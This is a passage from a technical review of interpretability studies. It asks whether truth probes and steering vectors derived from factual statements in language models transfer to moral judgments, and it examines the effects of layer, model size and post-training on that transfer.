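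Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of the side effects of steering. To reduce hallucination, they derived directions from correct and incorrect answers, then tested steered versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 750 short moral scenarios from ETHICS. One set of directions came from questions about facts in Wikipedia, and the other from questions about supplied passages, some of which contradicted facts the model had learned. Answers to the passage questions counted as correct if the passage supported them, even if they were false, so only the Wikipedia directions can count as factual truth directions.

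Across 30 runs, covering five steering methods, two kinds of hallucination and three models, steering against hallucination changed moral accuracy by a root mean square of 6.9 percentage points. Drops in accuracy made up 90% of the total squared change. A root mean square gives heavy weight to large changes, so four runs that each lost 19 points and 26 that lost nothing would produce the same figure.

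The other side effects make it doubtful that this result shows a link between factual and moral judgment. The same steering changed epistemic integrity scores by only 3.1 points, even though that category includes TruthfulQA, which a factual truth direction should have affected strongly. Removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests changed moral accuracy by 9.7 points, though this intervention has no obvious connection to truth. Moral answers in these small models seem easy to disturb. Some of the lost accuracy may also be unrelated to morality, since steered versions of Llama gave no valid answer to 3.4% of the moral questions, and the scoring counts those as failures.

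The steering settings also make the result harder to interpret. Siu and colleagues chose the strength and sign that worked best on a validation set, even if this meant subtracting the direction of correct answers. Of the 15 runs with Wikipedia questions, six removed the direction or fixed it at its average value for incorrect answers, three used a method whose sign has no set relation to correctness, and three subtracted the direction. Only the remaining three, which added the direction, clearly pushed the model toward correct answers.

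Two of those three were on Llama-3.1-8B, where steering improved factual accuracy by about half from a low starting point. These two come closest to testing whether a factual direction that improves factual accuracy also shifts moral judgment, but Siu and colleagues do not discuss their moral results separately. Even there, accuracy would be an incomplete measure, for the reason given in the worked example above. If the direction made every verdict look true, the model would accept more correct verdicts and more incorrect ones. Detecting this would require measuring the share of each that the model accepts, because overall accuracy might not show it.

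They also ran the experiment in reverse, steering with directions derived from right and wrong answers to the ETHICS scenarios. Moral accuracy barely changed in Qwen, improved moderately in Gemma and rose by up to 21.2% in Llama. With two of the methods, the steered Llama followed the passages it was given more closely but made more errors about facts it had to recall. A single direction for correctness should have improved recall too. The model also became more biased as its moral accuracy rose, so the direction did not improve its answers in every respect.

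*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives another reason not to read much into accuracy. It steered a model along three vectors for features of a moral situation, such as the relationship between the people involved, and measured the effects on ETHICS and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Performance fell somewhat as steering became stronger, by amounts that varied with the task and the vector. But on the commonsense part of ETHICS, accuracy was highest at large positive strengths for all three vectors. Since the vectors represent different features, a gain from all three need not come from any representation of moral correctness.

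Steering a model with a direction for honesty might also shift its moral judgments. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) used 800 pairs of prompts that described the model as "honest" or "dishonest" to steer it, and tested whether its answers to 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas changed. Unlike most studies of honesty, it measured the choice itself, such as whether a white lie is acceptable. In Gemma-3-1B, adding a fixed direction to the activations changed none of the answers on honesty. An adapter, which alters how the model's layers transform their inputs, changed 29.9% of them. But it also changed 47.0% of the answers to control questions about arithmetic and arbitrary preferences, which should have stayed the same.

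The scores for a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, show the same problem in more detail. Steering toward honesty raised the log-odds of the honest choice from 0.0 to 0.6, and those of the correct answer in arithmetic from 0.1 to 0.7. It raised the score on questions of preference, such as a favourite colour, by twice as much, from 1.8 to 3.0. Those questions have no correct answer, so a general push on the model's choices explains all three increases better than a shared direction for truth and morality does.

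In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) derived an honesty vector from factual claims and used it to steer Llama-2-13b-chat on 20 morally ambiguous questions. The vector was the average difference in the model's activations between two versions of each claim, one with a correct answer and an instruction to be honest, and one with an incorrect answer and an instruction to be dishonest. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged whether the steered or the ordinary response to each question was more honest.

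Steering toward dishonesty had a clear effect. Claude rated the unsteered response more honest on 80% of the questions and the steered one more honest on 5%, and GPT-4's figures were 85% and 10%. Steering toward honesty had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. The judges rated only honesty, so a model that lied about its moral views could receive the same rating as one whose views had changed.

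The vector may not represent factual truth. Ackerman steered at the line break before the word "Answer", where the model has not yet seen the correct or incorrect answer. Every claim appeared with both an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest, so the claims cancel out of the average difference at that position. If the vector was also computed there, it captures only the effect of the instructions. Such a vector could make a model behave like a dishonest character in moral conversations without changing its representation of which claims are true.

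## Do moral probes transfer even among moral questions?

A truth probe trained on facts might fail on a moral dataset because the model treats facts and morals differently. It might also fail because moral datasets differ so much that even a probe trained on one fails on another. Measuring transfer between moral datasets helps separate these explanations.

### Transfer among the five parts of ETHICS

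Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained moral probes on each of the five parts of ETHICS, in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used a different question for each part and gave every item two answers, A and B. They read the activation at the last token of the prompt.

| Part of ETHICS | The prompt presents | Question |
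|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | An everyday scenario | Is this morally acceptable? |
| Deontology (duties) | A scenario and an excuse | Should this scenario occur? |
| Justice | A scenario about fairness | Is this scenario just? |
| Virtue | A behaviour and a character trait | Does this behavior reflect this trait? |
| Utilitarianism | Two scenarios | Which is preferable? |

In Llama-3.3-70B, probes tested on new items from the part they were trained on reached accuracies between 84% (utilitarianism) and 95% (virtue). Accuracy dropped sharply when probes were tested on a different part. A deontology probe scored 67% on virtue items, and a commonsense probe scored 51% on justice items, about the same as guessing. Xu and colleagues show the other transfer scores only as heat maps.

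The deontology probe's 67% on virtue questions may be worse than always answering "no". ETHICS pairs each virtue scenario with one trait that fits and four that don't, so "no" is right 80% of the time unless the researchers balanced the answers in their test set.

The transfers that failed also differed between models. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, commonsense probes failed on all the other parts of ETHICS. In Mistral-7B, probes from the other parts were close to chance on virtue, while virtue probes transferred moderately well to them. A researcher who tested a fact-trained probe on one part of ETHICS in one model could therefore get the opposite result with another part or model.

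Xu and colleagues conclude that models don't reduce ethics to a single scale from good to bad. They argue that probes relying on surface cues would transfer equally well to every part of the dataset. But each part has its own template, so a cue that works in one may be missing from another, which could also make transfer uneven.

The labels also mean different things. "Rude" can be the right trait for a bad act, so the label on a virtue item shows whether a description fits, much as the label on a factual item does. A probe that detected only how good an act was would fail on virtue items even if the model had a single scale for goodness.

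Two later checks by Xu and colleagues support a cautious reading. When they reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions for the old and new versions correlated only weakly, so the probes relied partly on the benchmark's wording. Steering along the probe directions shifted the model's preference between A and B but didn't make its moral answers more accurate.

### A correct ranking with the wrong cut-off

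The 51% is an accuracy, so it depends on the probe's cut-off as well as its direction. Suppose a probe gives two moral sentences scores of 3 and 2, and two neutral sentences −1 and −2. A cut-off of 0 separates them perfectly. On another kind of text, every score is higher by 4, so the moral texts score 7 and 6 and the neutral ones 3 and 2. The moral texts still rank above the neutral ones, so the AUROC is 1, but all four scores are above 0. The probe therefore labels everything moral and is right half the time. A cut-off of 4.5 would separate the texts perfectly.

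*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports this pattern in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. The study used Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each concern, it trained a probe to separate 32 moral sentences from 32 matched neutral ones, then tested the probes on short dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller.

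With the cut-offs learned in training, the authority and loyalty probes did little better than chance on the dilemmas. But for each of the six foundations, the dilemma scored higher than its matched neutral text in more than 95% of pairs. So the directions transferred, and the poor results came from the cut-offs. Comparing matched pairs is more lenient than AUROC, which would also compare each dilemma with the neutral texts matched to other dilemmas.

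These probes detected a moral topic, not a correct verdict, but a shifted cut-off could affect verdicts in the same way, and it may have affected the ETHICS probes. Xu and colleagues centred all activations on the average of the training data, so any constant difference between two templates remained in the scores. Their probes were also very confident when they failed, with an average gap of more than 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. In the example above, logistic regression would convert the scores 7, 6, 3 and 2 into probabilities averaging 0.96, while only half the labels were right, a gap of 0.46.

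Xu and colleagues interpret the high confidence as a sign that the ethical frameworks share features. A shifted cut-off is a simpler explanation, and measuring AUROC would test it. If the commonsense probe's AUROC on justice were also close to 0.5, its direction would have failed to transfer, regardless of the cut-off.

Probes for other purposes also work less well when the kind of text changes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained to detect cyberattack requests in short prompts generalised poorly to long ones.

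### How much do moral directions overlap?

In OLMo-2 1B, the six moral foundation directions had an average cosine of about 0.26 with each other. The same procedure gave an average of 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense, sentiment and topic. If each moral direction is the sum of a part common to all six and a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles, the common part makes up about 26% of each direction's squared length.

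The common part may not be specific to morality. Moral sentences are often emotionally charged, and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* leaves the question open. The size of the cosine also depends on the neutral text. When the study compared six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of a matched set for each concept, their average cosine rose to 0.53. The 0.26 is therefore meaningful only relative to the 0.013, which also came from a comparison with matched sets.

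Changing the dataset seems to have altered the directions more than changing the foundation did. In OLMo-2 7B, the study computed a second set of directions from 30 vignettes that other researchers had written and validated with human respondents. The care directions from the two datasets had a cosine of 0.19, and the other foundations ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, directions for different foundations within the original dataset averaged 0.41. Noise explains part of the contrast, because there were only five vignettes per foundation. The method also used shared neutral sentences, which pull the directions within a dataset together.

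These are ordinary cosines, so they could be low even if the probes ranked texts in much the same way. For example, the directions of probes trained directly on dilemmas had only about 12% of their squared length in the plane of the two relevant foundation directions. The foundation directions still ranked the dilemmas almost perfectly.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured transfer to text from a different source. In 14 models, they built directions for five moral foundations, using about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and then used the directions to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the seven base models, every direction separated the moral posts from a baseline of social norms, but the lowest AUROC they report is only 0.55.

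The strongest result was a separation of 0.71 standard deviations, for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B. If the scores are normally distributed and the two groups differ only in their average, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69. Even that is somewhat inflated, because Yu and colleagues picked the layer with the greatest separation for each direction.

The gap between 0.69 and the near-perfect ranking of the dilemmas probably has several causes. The Reddit test required distinguishing one moral concern from other social content, while the dilemma test compared moral text with neutral text. In addition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated both the training sentences and the dilemmas, so transfer between them may be weak evidence of transfer to text that people wrote for their own purposes.

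### Distinct directions with similar effects

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (ICML 2026) examined six moral systems in 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system had its own direction, but all the directions lay in a shared low-dimensional "endorsement subspace". Intervening along one system's direction could substitute for intervening along another's, though some substitutions worked better than others.

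A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the shared space has two coordinates, x and y, with a Kantian direction (1, 0) and a utilitarian direction (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Suppose also that the model's Kantian verdict depends on x + 0.8y and its utilitarian verdict on 0.3x + y. Steering one unit along the utilitarian direction moves the Kantian verdict by 0.8, nearly as much as steering along the Kantian direction does. Steering one unit along the Kantian direction moves the utilitarian verdict by only 0.3. The utilitarian direction is therefore a good substitute for the Kantian one, but not the reverse, even though their cosine is 0.

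A fact-trained probe might likewise pick up only one direction in this space, and so transfer to some moral systems but not others. The study compared moral systems with one another, so it can't show whether the model also uses the endorsement subspace when it accepts a factual claim. The Valence-Assent Axis described earlier suggests that the model might.

### What do framework steering vectors control?

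Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested whether a vector named after an ethical framework steers a model specifically toward that framework. They compared two rival frameworks, Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, which judges an act by how much welfare results. They built each vector by recording the model's activations under an instruction to apply the framework, then subtracting its activations under a neutral instruction to make a decision and explain it.

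Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1 on how well it applied each framework. For each framework, Xu and Sun compared its score under its own vector with its score under the rival vector and averaged the two differences. A result of zero means the vectors are interchangeable on average. They made the same comparison between the two written instructions. The table gives results for 32 new moral situations.

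| Model | Difference between instructions | Difference between vectors | Pairs of steered responses that were identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 33% |

In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo's answer was to follow the policy, and its reasons scored 0.83 on both the Kantian and utilitarian frameworks. An instruction to reason as a Kantian raised the Kantian score to 1 and lowered the utilitarian score to 0. Steering with either the Kantian or the utilitarian vector made only minor changes to the wording of the original answer.

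The Kantian and utilitarian vectors behave alike because they point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.90. They can be written as v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d, where s is the part they share and d is the part that distinguishes them. If the vectors have equal length and a cosine of c, then d accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each one's squared length, which is only 5% to 8% here. The shared part makes up the rest, and it closely resembled the effect of a generic instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework.

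The test can detect vectors that do differ. Xu and Sun used the same method to build vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, and their cosine similarity was only 0.2 to 0.5. At twice their natural strength, the difference between them was 0.22 to 0.28, and each vector moved responses toward its own tone.

*Where Paths Split* reports more success with ethical frameworks. Its method edits the model at points where the processing of utilitarian and deontological reasoning diverges, and increases reasoning in the targeted framework by using directions chosen to tell the two apart. Xu and Sun also tried steering with only the part of the steering vector that distinguishes the frameworks. At its natural strength, this part had about a tenth of the effect of the written instructions, no more than a random direction had. Stronger steering achieved 25% to 40% of the effect before the quality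 of the responses fell too far. The models seem to represent the difference between the frameworks, but that difference is a small part of an ordinary steering vector.

A truth probe can avoid this problem if its correct and incorrect statements come with the same instruction, because the instruction cancels out when the activations for one set are subtracted from those for the other. The problem would return if a researcher built a "factual" vector and a "moral" vector by contrasting prompts that ask for a judgment with prompts that don't. The two vectors could have high cosine similarity, and could steer both kinds of answer, just because both encode the request.

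### Which moral statements remain untested?

A result from one moral dataset doesn't show how a probe performs on moral questions in general. To interpret a failure, researchers could compare the fact-trained probe with probes trained on other moral datasets. If a fact-trained probe and a commonsense probe both have an AUROC of 0.55 on justice, the failure is not specific to probes trained on facts. If the commonsense probe reaches 0.9 while the fact-trained probe stays at 0.55, a gap between facts and morals becomes a much better explanation. The successful transfer that Ying and colleagues found was on short commonsense scenarios, so it may not extend to duties, fairness or character.

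Those scenarios all end in a verdict on a particular act. No published experiment appears to have tested a fact-trained truth probe on general principles, such as "Breaking promises is wrong." Researchers could present a principle in exactly the same format as a factual statement, because it is a complete sentence and needs no preceding message to explain what "this" refers to. But most principles have exceptions, and a model might treat a principle as false because of them. "Breaking promises is usually wrong" avoids this problem but makes a slightly different claim.

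Moral statements that mention truth explicitly, such as "It is true that breaking the promise was wrong", also seem to be untested. According to deflationary theories of truth, "It is true that" adds nothing to the claim, so the correct label is the same as for "Breaking the promise was wrong". A model might still process the two versions differently. If a fact-trained probe failed on the shorter version but succeeded on the longer one, the added words may have led the model to assess the verdict as it would a factual claim. The test would need matching statements that begin "It is false that", and factual statements with both openings, to check that the probe wasn't responding to the word "true".

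Contested claims, such as "Euthanasia is wrong", have no agreed labels, so researchers can't use them to calculate an AUROC. They could instead check whether a fact-trained probe gives opposite scores to the claim and its negation, and whether the higher-scoring statement matches the model's answer to a prompt about the claim. Contested factual claims, such as disputed claims about history, would be a useful comparison. If the probe scored both kinds of claim inconsistently, disagreement would be a more likely cause than moral content.

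## How do the results change with layer, model size and training?

Only Ying and colleagues have tested truth probes on both facts and moral verdicts. They report moral transfer at a single layer in each of two chat models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so their results show little about the effects of layer, size or training. Other studies covered more layers, sizes and stages of training, but they did not test truth probes on both kinds of statement.

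| Study | What it compared | Layer | Size | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Factual and moral truth | Chosen layer: 33 of 80 in the 70B model | 8B similar to 70B | Chat models transfer less than base models, but to sycophantic answers, not moral verdicts |
| Lu and colleagues | An axis for opinions and an axis for letter order | 42% to 74% of the way through | No steady trend from 3B to 72B | Chat models only |
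| *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* | Moral verdicts and verdicts by other norms | Same or adjacent layer in 13 of 14 models with the word "morally" in the prompt | Similar from 1B to 14B | Similar attention heads before and after |
| *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* | Six moral systems | Not reported | Found from 7B to 72B | Present in base models, changed by supervised fine-tuning |
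| *Value Entanglement* | Moral and grammatical value | Peak at layer 10, 21 or 40, depending on the model | No correlation with parameter count | Present before and after, but the amount differs in two of three models |
| Poulis and colleagues | Affirmative and negated facts | Reversed in layers 4 to 10 of 32, good from the middle | Not compared here | Chat models only |
| Marks and Tegmark | Kinds of factual statement | Opposed early, aligned late | Opposed at 13B, aligned at 70B | Not compared |

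Only the layer and size cells in the first row concern transfer between facts and moral verdicts. All the other cells, including the training cell in the first row, concern related questions. The second row comes closest because it compares a value axis with a truth axis, but that value axis represents what the model supports, not which verdicts are correct.

### Where in the model does transfer appear?

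In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements about cities separates true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same form from layer 4 onward. But Poulis and colleagues found that from layer 4 to layer 10 the same probe has an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, meaning it almost always ranks false ones above true ones. By the middle layers it ranks them correctly.

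They traced the change to the general truth direction t_G and the polarity direction t_P described earlier. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by the middle layers t_G was dominant.

The earlier formula for these two directions also predicts what should happen to the geometry along the way. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine between the true–false difference for affirmative sentences and the one for negated sentences is

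(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

If the explained variation is proportional to squared length, the cosine is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38), or about −0.58, at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. It then rises toward 1 as t_P fades. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions separating true from false for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in the early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and the same later.

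Bürger and colleagues based their two-direction account on layer 12 of an 8B Llama model, where the two directions happen to be about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the account describes a stage of the model's processing rather than a fixed property of its truth directions.

Harder statements reach that stage later, if at all. In the same 8B model, probes for arithmetic and for counting cities in a list became accurate only in later layers, and no single layer was best for every task. Evaluating a moral statement may also take more steps than evaluating a fact about a city. If so, at a layer chosen for factual statements, the model could have finished evaluating the fact but not the moral statement. The probe would then transfer poorly, which would look like evidence that the model represents factual and moral truth separately.

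The best evidence on which layer moral verdicts form in comes from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, which used pairs of phrases such as comforting and mocking a crying child. For each pair, the study copied the last token's activation from the run on the morally better phrase into the run on the worse one, one layer at a time. It recorded the first layer where this closed half the gap between the model's answers to the two phrases.

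When the prompt ended in "is morally", this layer was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence in 7 of the 14 models, and one layer apart in another 6. When the prompt ended in just "is", it was the same in 11 models. The word "morally" had a larger effect than the topic did, moving the layer from 53% to 67% of the way through the model, which is four or five layers later in a 32-layer model.

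Moral content by itself therefore doesn't seem to delay a verdict much. But the comparison pairs were not plain factual claims. Even the pairs about evidence, such as checking a surprising statistic before citing it or simply trusting it, are about whether someone acted well. The result also shows how wording could distort a test of transfer. If only the moral prompts contain a word like "morally", a probe at one layer may read the two kinds of statement at different stages of processing.

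Layers that work well for shared judgments lie at different depths in different models. Lu and colleagues used layers between 42% and 74% of the way through their eight models, with an average of 59%. The depth seems to depend more on model family than on size. In their five Qwen models it ranged from 60% to 74%, and the smallest model had the deepest layer, while it was 42% in Llama-3.1-8B and 45% in Mistral-7B. Ying and colleagues chose a layer about 41% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B, close to the figure for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The two teams used different criteria to choose layers, so the match could be a coincidence.

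*Value Entanglement* scored sentences along one direction for moral goodness and another for grammatical correctness, using sentences in which the two properties were unrelated. The correlation between the scores peaked at a different depth in each model: layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, where it reached 0.75, layer 10 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, and the last of the 40 layers in Mistral-Small-24B.

Even the sign of the correlation between moral and economic value depended on the layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, sentences describing better acts tended to score higher for economic value at layer 9 (correlation 0.37) but lower at layer 17 (−0.80). Gemma and Mistral showed the same reversal. Someone who examined only one of these layers could therefore draw the opposite conclusion from someone who examined only the other.

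### How can the choice of layer flatter a result?

Researchers usually have to pick a layer before reporting a transfer score, and they often try several and keep the best. Ying and colleagues computed the average transfer score at every fifth layer of the 70B model, about 16 layers in all, and kept the top five. On those layers they compared three types of probe and three ways of using the tokens. They then tried six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. At each step they kept the option that transferred best on the same datasets they used for the results.

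Reporting only the highest of many scores tends to inflate the result, because some scores are high by chance. If the true AUROC were 0.90 at all 16 layers, and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would average about 0.935. The real inflation is probably much smaller, because errors at neighbouring layers tend to be correlated and each score was an average over many pairs of datasets.

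Reporting only the best layer's score could also mislead readers even if every score were exact. If probes trained on facts had an AUROC of 0.95 on moral verdicts at one layer and 0.65 at the other 15, the published score would be 0.95. That number would be correct for its layer, but a reader might take it to describe the model in general. Ying and colleagues show that the average transfer varies by layer and peaks at intermediate layers, but they don't show the curve for facts and moral verdicts alone.

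How much this matters for the moral result depends on which data the researchers used to choose the layer. The paper's text describes an average over all five kinds of truth, which gives 20 combinations of training and test data, 8 of them involving moral verdicts. But the caption of the matching figure names the dataset without its ethical part, which leaves four kinds and 12 combinations, none of them moral. If the caption is right, the moral scores are a fair test, because the researchers chose the layer using other statements.

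If fact-trained probes had failed on moral verdicts at every layer, picking the best layer would not have made them succeed. The selection is therefore more a reason to distrust the exact scores, and to avoid assuming that they hold at every layer, than to reject the finding that the probes transfer.

Lu and colleagues avoided part of the problem by computing their value axis twice, once from A/B answers and once from ratings, and choosing layers where the two versions agreed. That comparison used no factual statements, so the choice of layers cannot have produced the axis's close match with the truth of letter-order statements. Layer choice is more likely to have affected the steering results, because the team selected a representative layer from a band of suitable ones and mentions preliminary experiments in which steering at these layers tended to have a stronger effect.

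The same problem arises with attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Heads selected on one set of moral pairs tend to seem specific to moral content on that set, partly by chance. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* therefore tested its chosen heads on 227 new pairs, where their apparent preference for moral content disappeared. The equivalent for layers would be to choose one using only factual statements and then measure moral transfer at that layer.

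### Do larger models share more between facts and morals?

The idea that truth directions become more general as models get larger comes from Marks and Tegmark, who compared three LLaMA-2 models in 2023. They plotted activations for statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" along the two directions of greatest variation. In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70B model, true statements separated from false ones along the same direction for both.

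They inferred that small models represent superficial features and large ones represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth. The plots are weaker evidence for this than they look because they show only the directions along which activations vary most. The 7B model could have had a common truth direction along which its activations varied too little to appear in the plots. For example, Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well even though true and false statements were mixed together in similar plots of their data.

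Newer small models also do better than the 2023 comparison would suggest. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is only slightly larger than the 7B model, the fact-trained probes described above handle negation from the middle layers on. These models differ in more than parameter count, so the 2023 comparison doesn't establish how large a model must be.

The only evidence on how model size affects transfer to moral verdicts comes from Ying and colleagues, who found a similar pattern of transfer in their 8B and 70B models. This suggests that sharing between facts and morals does not require a very large model, since the 8B model should otherwise have failed. But two models from one family cannot establish a trend, and their moral scores could still differ moderately even if the pattern is similar.

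Lu and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes, from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-72B. Their value and truth axes did not match more closely in larger models. Scores along the two axes correlated at 0.999 in the 3B model and 0.988 in the 72B model, with the other three Qwen models in between. The lowest correlation among all eight models was 0.74, in Llama-3.1-8B.

Model size seemed to matter more for what the value axis tracks. On the letter-order statements, the 3B model's axis predicted the model's own answers with an AUROC of 0.999 and the correct answers with 0.72, so it tracked the model's answers even when they were wrong. In the 72B model, the AUROC was 0.94 for the model's own answers and 0.999 for the correct ones. That model answered only 78% of the statements correctly, so its axis separated true from false statements better than its answers did.

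The other models don't support a steady change in the axis from agreement to truth as models grow, although these two suggest one. For the correct answers, the AUROC was 0.92 in the 7B Qwen model, 0.99 in the 14B and 0.96 in the 32B. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 in three models from other families with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

An axis can follow a model's answers closely and still carry information about truth, as it did in Mistral-7B. The model answered 51% of the statements correctly, about the rate of guessing, yet the axis had an AUROC of 1.00 for the model's own answers and 0.89 for the correct ones. With equal numbers of true and false statements, these three figures are compatible only if the model gave the same answer to more than four fifths of the statements. The axis ranked the statements fairly well by truth, but the model's cut-off between true and false was badly placed, so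 many of its answers were wrong.

Among models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, size made little difference to whether moral verdicts rely on separate components. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* tested 14 models in this range. For each model, the study divided the selected heads' share of the effect on moral verdicts by their share of the effect on other verdicts about conduct. A ratio of 1 means equal shares, and the study had set 1.5 in advance as the threshold for a strong moral preference. Every model fell below that threshold, with ratios from 0.83 to 1.22 with "morally" in the prompt and from 0.70 to 1.08 without it.

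Model size was almost uncorrelated with how much models mixed up different kinds of value in *Value Entanglement*, which asked many models to rate sentences for morality, grammar and the price of an object mentioned in passing. Across models, parameter count had a correlation of 0.03 with the overlap between moral and grammatical ratings, and −0.08 with the overlap between moral and economic ratings. Small models might be expected to mix up these values more than large ones, because they have fewer dimensions and so may have to store more concepts on overlapping directions.

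When a correlation across model families is near zero, differences between the families may still mask an effect of size in some of them. In Gemma 3, the correlation between moral and economic ratings was 0.89 for the 4B model and 0.14 for the 27B model. In Qwen2.5, it was 0.73 at 7B, 0.48 at 32B and 0.57 at 72B, with no clear trend. These ratings measure behaviour and don't show which directions a model uses.

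All the results on activations come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The largest has about 72 billion parameters. *Value Entanglement* also collected ratings from closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but could not examine their activations. We don't know how well fact-trained probes transfer to moral verdicts in larger models, and there is little basis for a guess because the tested models show no clear trend with size.

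### What changes between base and chat models?

Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models mainly to learn why probes fail on sycophantic answers. They trained probes on the four non-moral kinds of truth and tested them on those answers. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 8B and 70B Llama base models, but fell to 0.59 in the 8B chat model and 0.62 in the 70B chat model. They conclude that post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of truth.

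The result depends on how the probes were fitted. In the two Qwen models tested, the drop appeared only with much stronger regularisation than in the main experiment. Strong regularisation penalises the large weights a probe needs to use coordinates that barely vary, so the probe relies more on coordinates that vary a lot. Post-training in Qwen may therefore have made the shared information less prominent without removing it. The base models' 0.74 was also modest, so even they did not represent sycophancy and factual falsehood in quite the same way.

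None of this shows whether post-training affects how well fact-trained probes transfer to moral verdicts. It might, because developers train chat models to give acceptable moral answers. If the probes sort moral verdicts partly by detecting the expected reply, as suggested earlier, they should do worse in a base model, which has had no such training, than in a chat model. If they detect correctness that the model learned from ordinary text, they should do about equally well in both.

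The closest thing to a base-model result is how transfer varies by layer. In every model family that Ying and colleagues tested, average transfer among kinds of truth peaked at the same layer in the base and chat versions, but fell more sharply in the base model's later layers. Comparing the two versions at a late layer could therefore show a much larger effect of training than comparing them at the peak. It is again unclear from their labelling whether the average includes moral verdicts.

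Studies that test only moral judgment suggest that its main structure exists before post-training. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* measured how much each attention head contributed to moral verdicts in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The pattern across heads correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 between the two versions. Instruction tuning changed the strength of the effects more than their pattern, at least in small models. The summed effect of all heads fell by 48% in Llama-3.2-1B, while in the three largest models the change ranged from −14% to +20%. The study gave both versions plain text without chat formatting, so the comparison may miss changes that appear only in conversation.

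*Value Entanglement* likewise found that moral value overlapped with grammatical and economic value in base models, so post-training was not needed to produce the overlap. Its discussion describes the overlap as equal before and after post-training, but its figures support this only for Qwen2.5-7B. At one layer of Mistral-Small-24B, the correlation between moral and grammatical scores differed by 1.07 between the base and post-trained versions. A gap larger than 1 means the correlation was positive in one version and negative in the other, so post-training could apparently reverse it at some layers.

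*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* found that the shared subspace for moral endorsement is already present in base models. Chat models typically go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers, and then preference learning, which rewards the answers that raters prefer. Of these two stages, only supervised fine-tuning reshaped the subspace. The choice of example answers may therefore affect moral directions more than the later rewards do.

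The study did not follow factual truth through the same training stages. Supervised fine-tuning could have moved the moral directions closer to the factual ones, moved them further away, or moved both sets of directions together. Each of these changes would affect a probe trained on facts differently.
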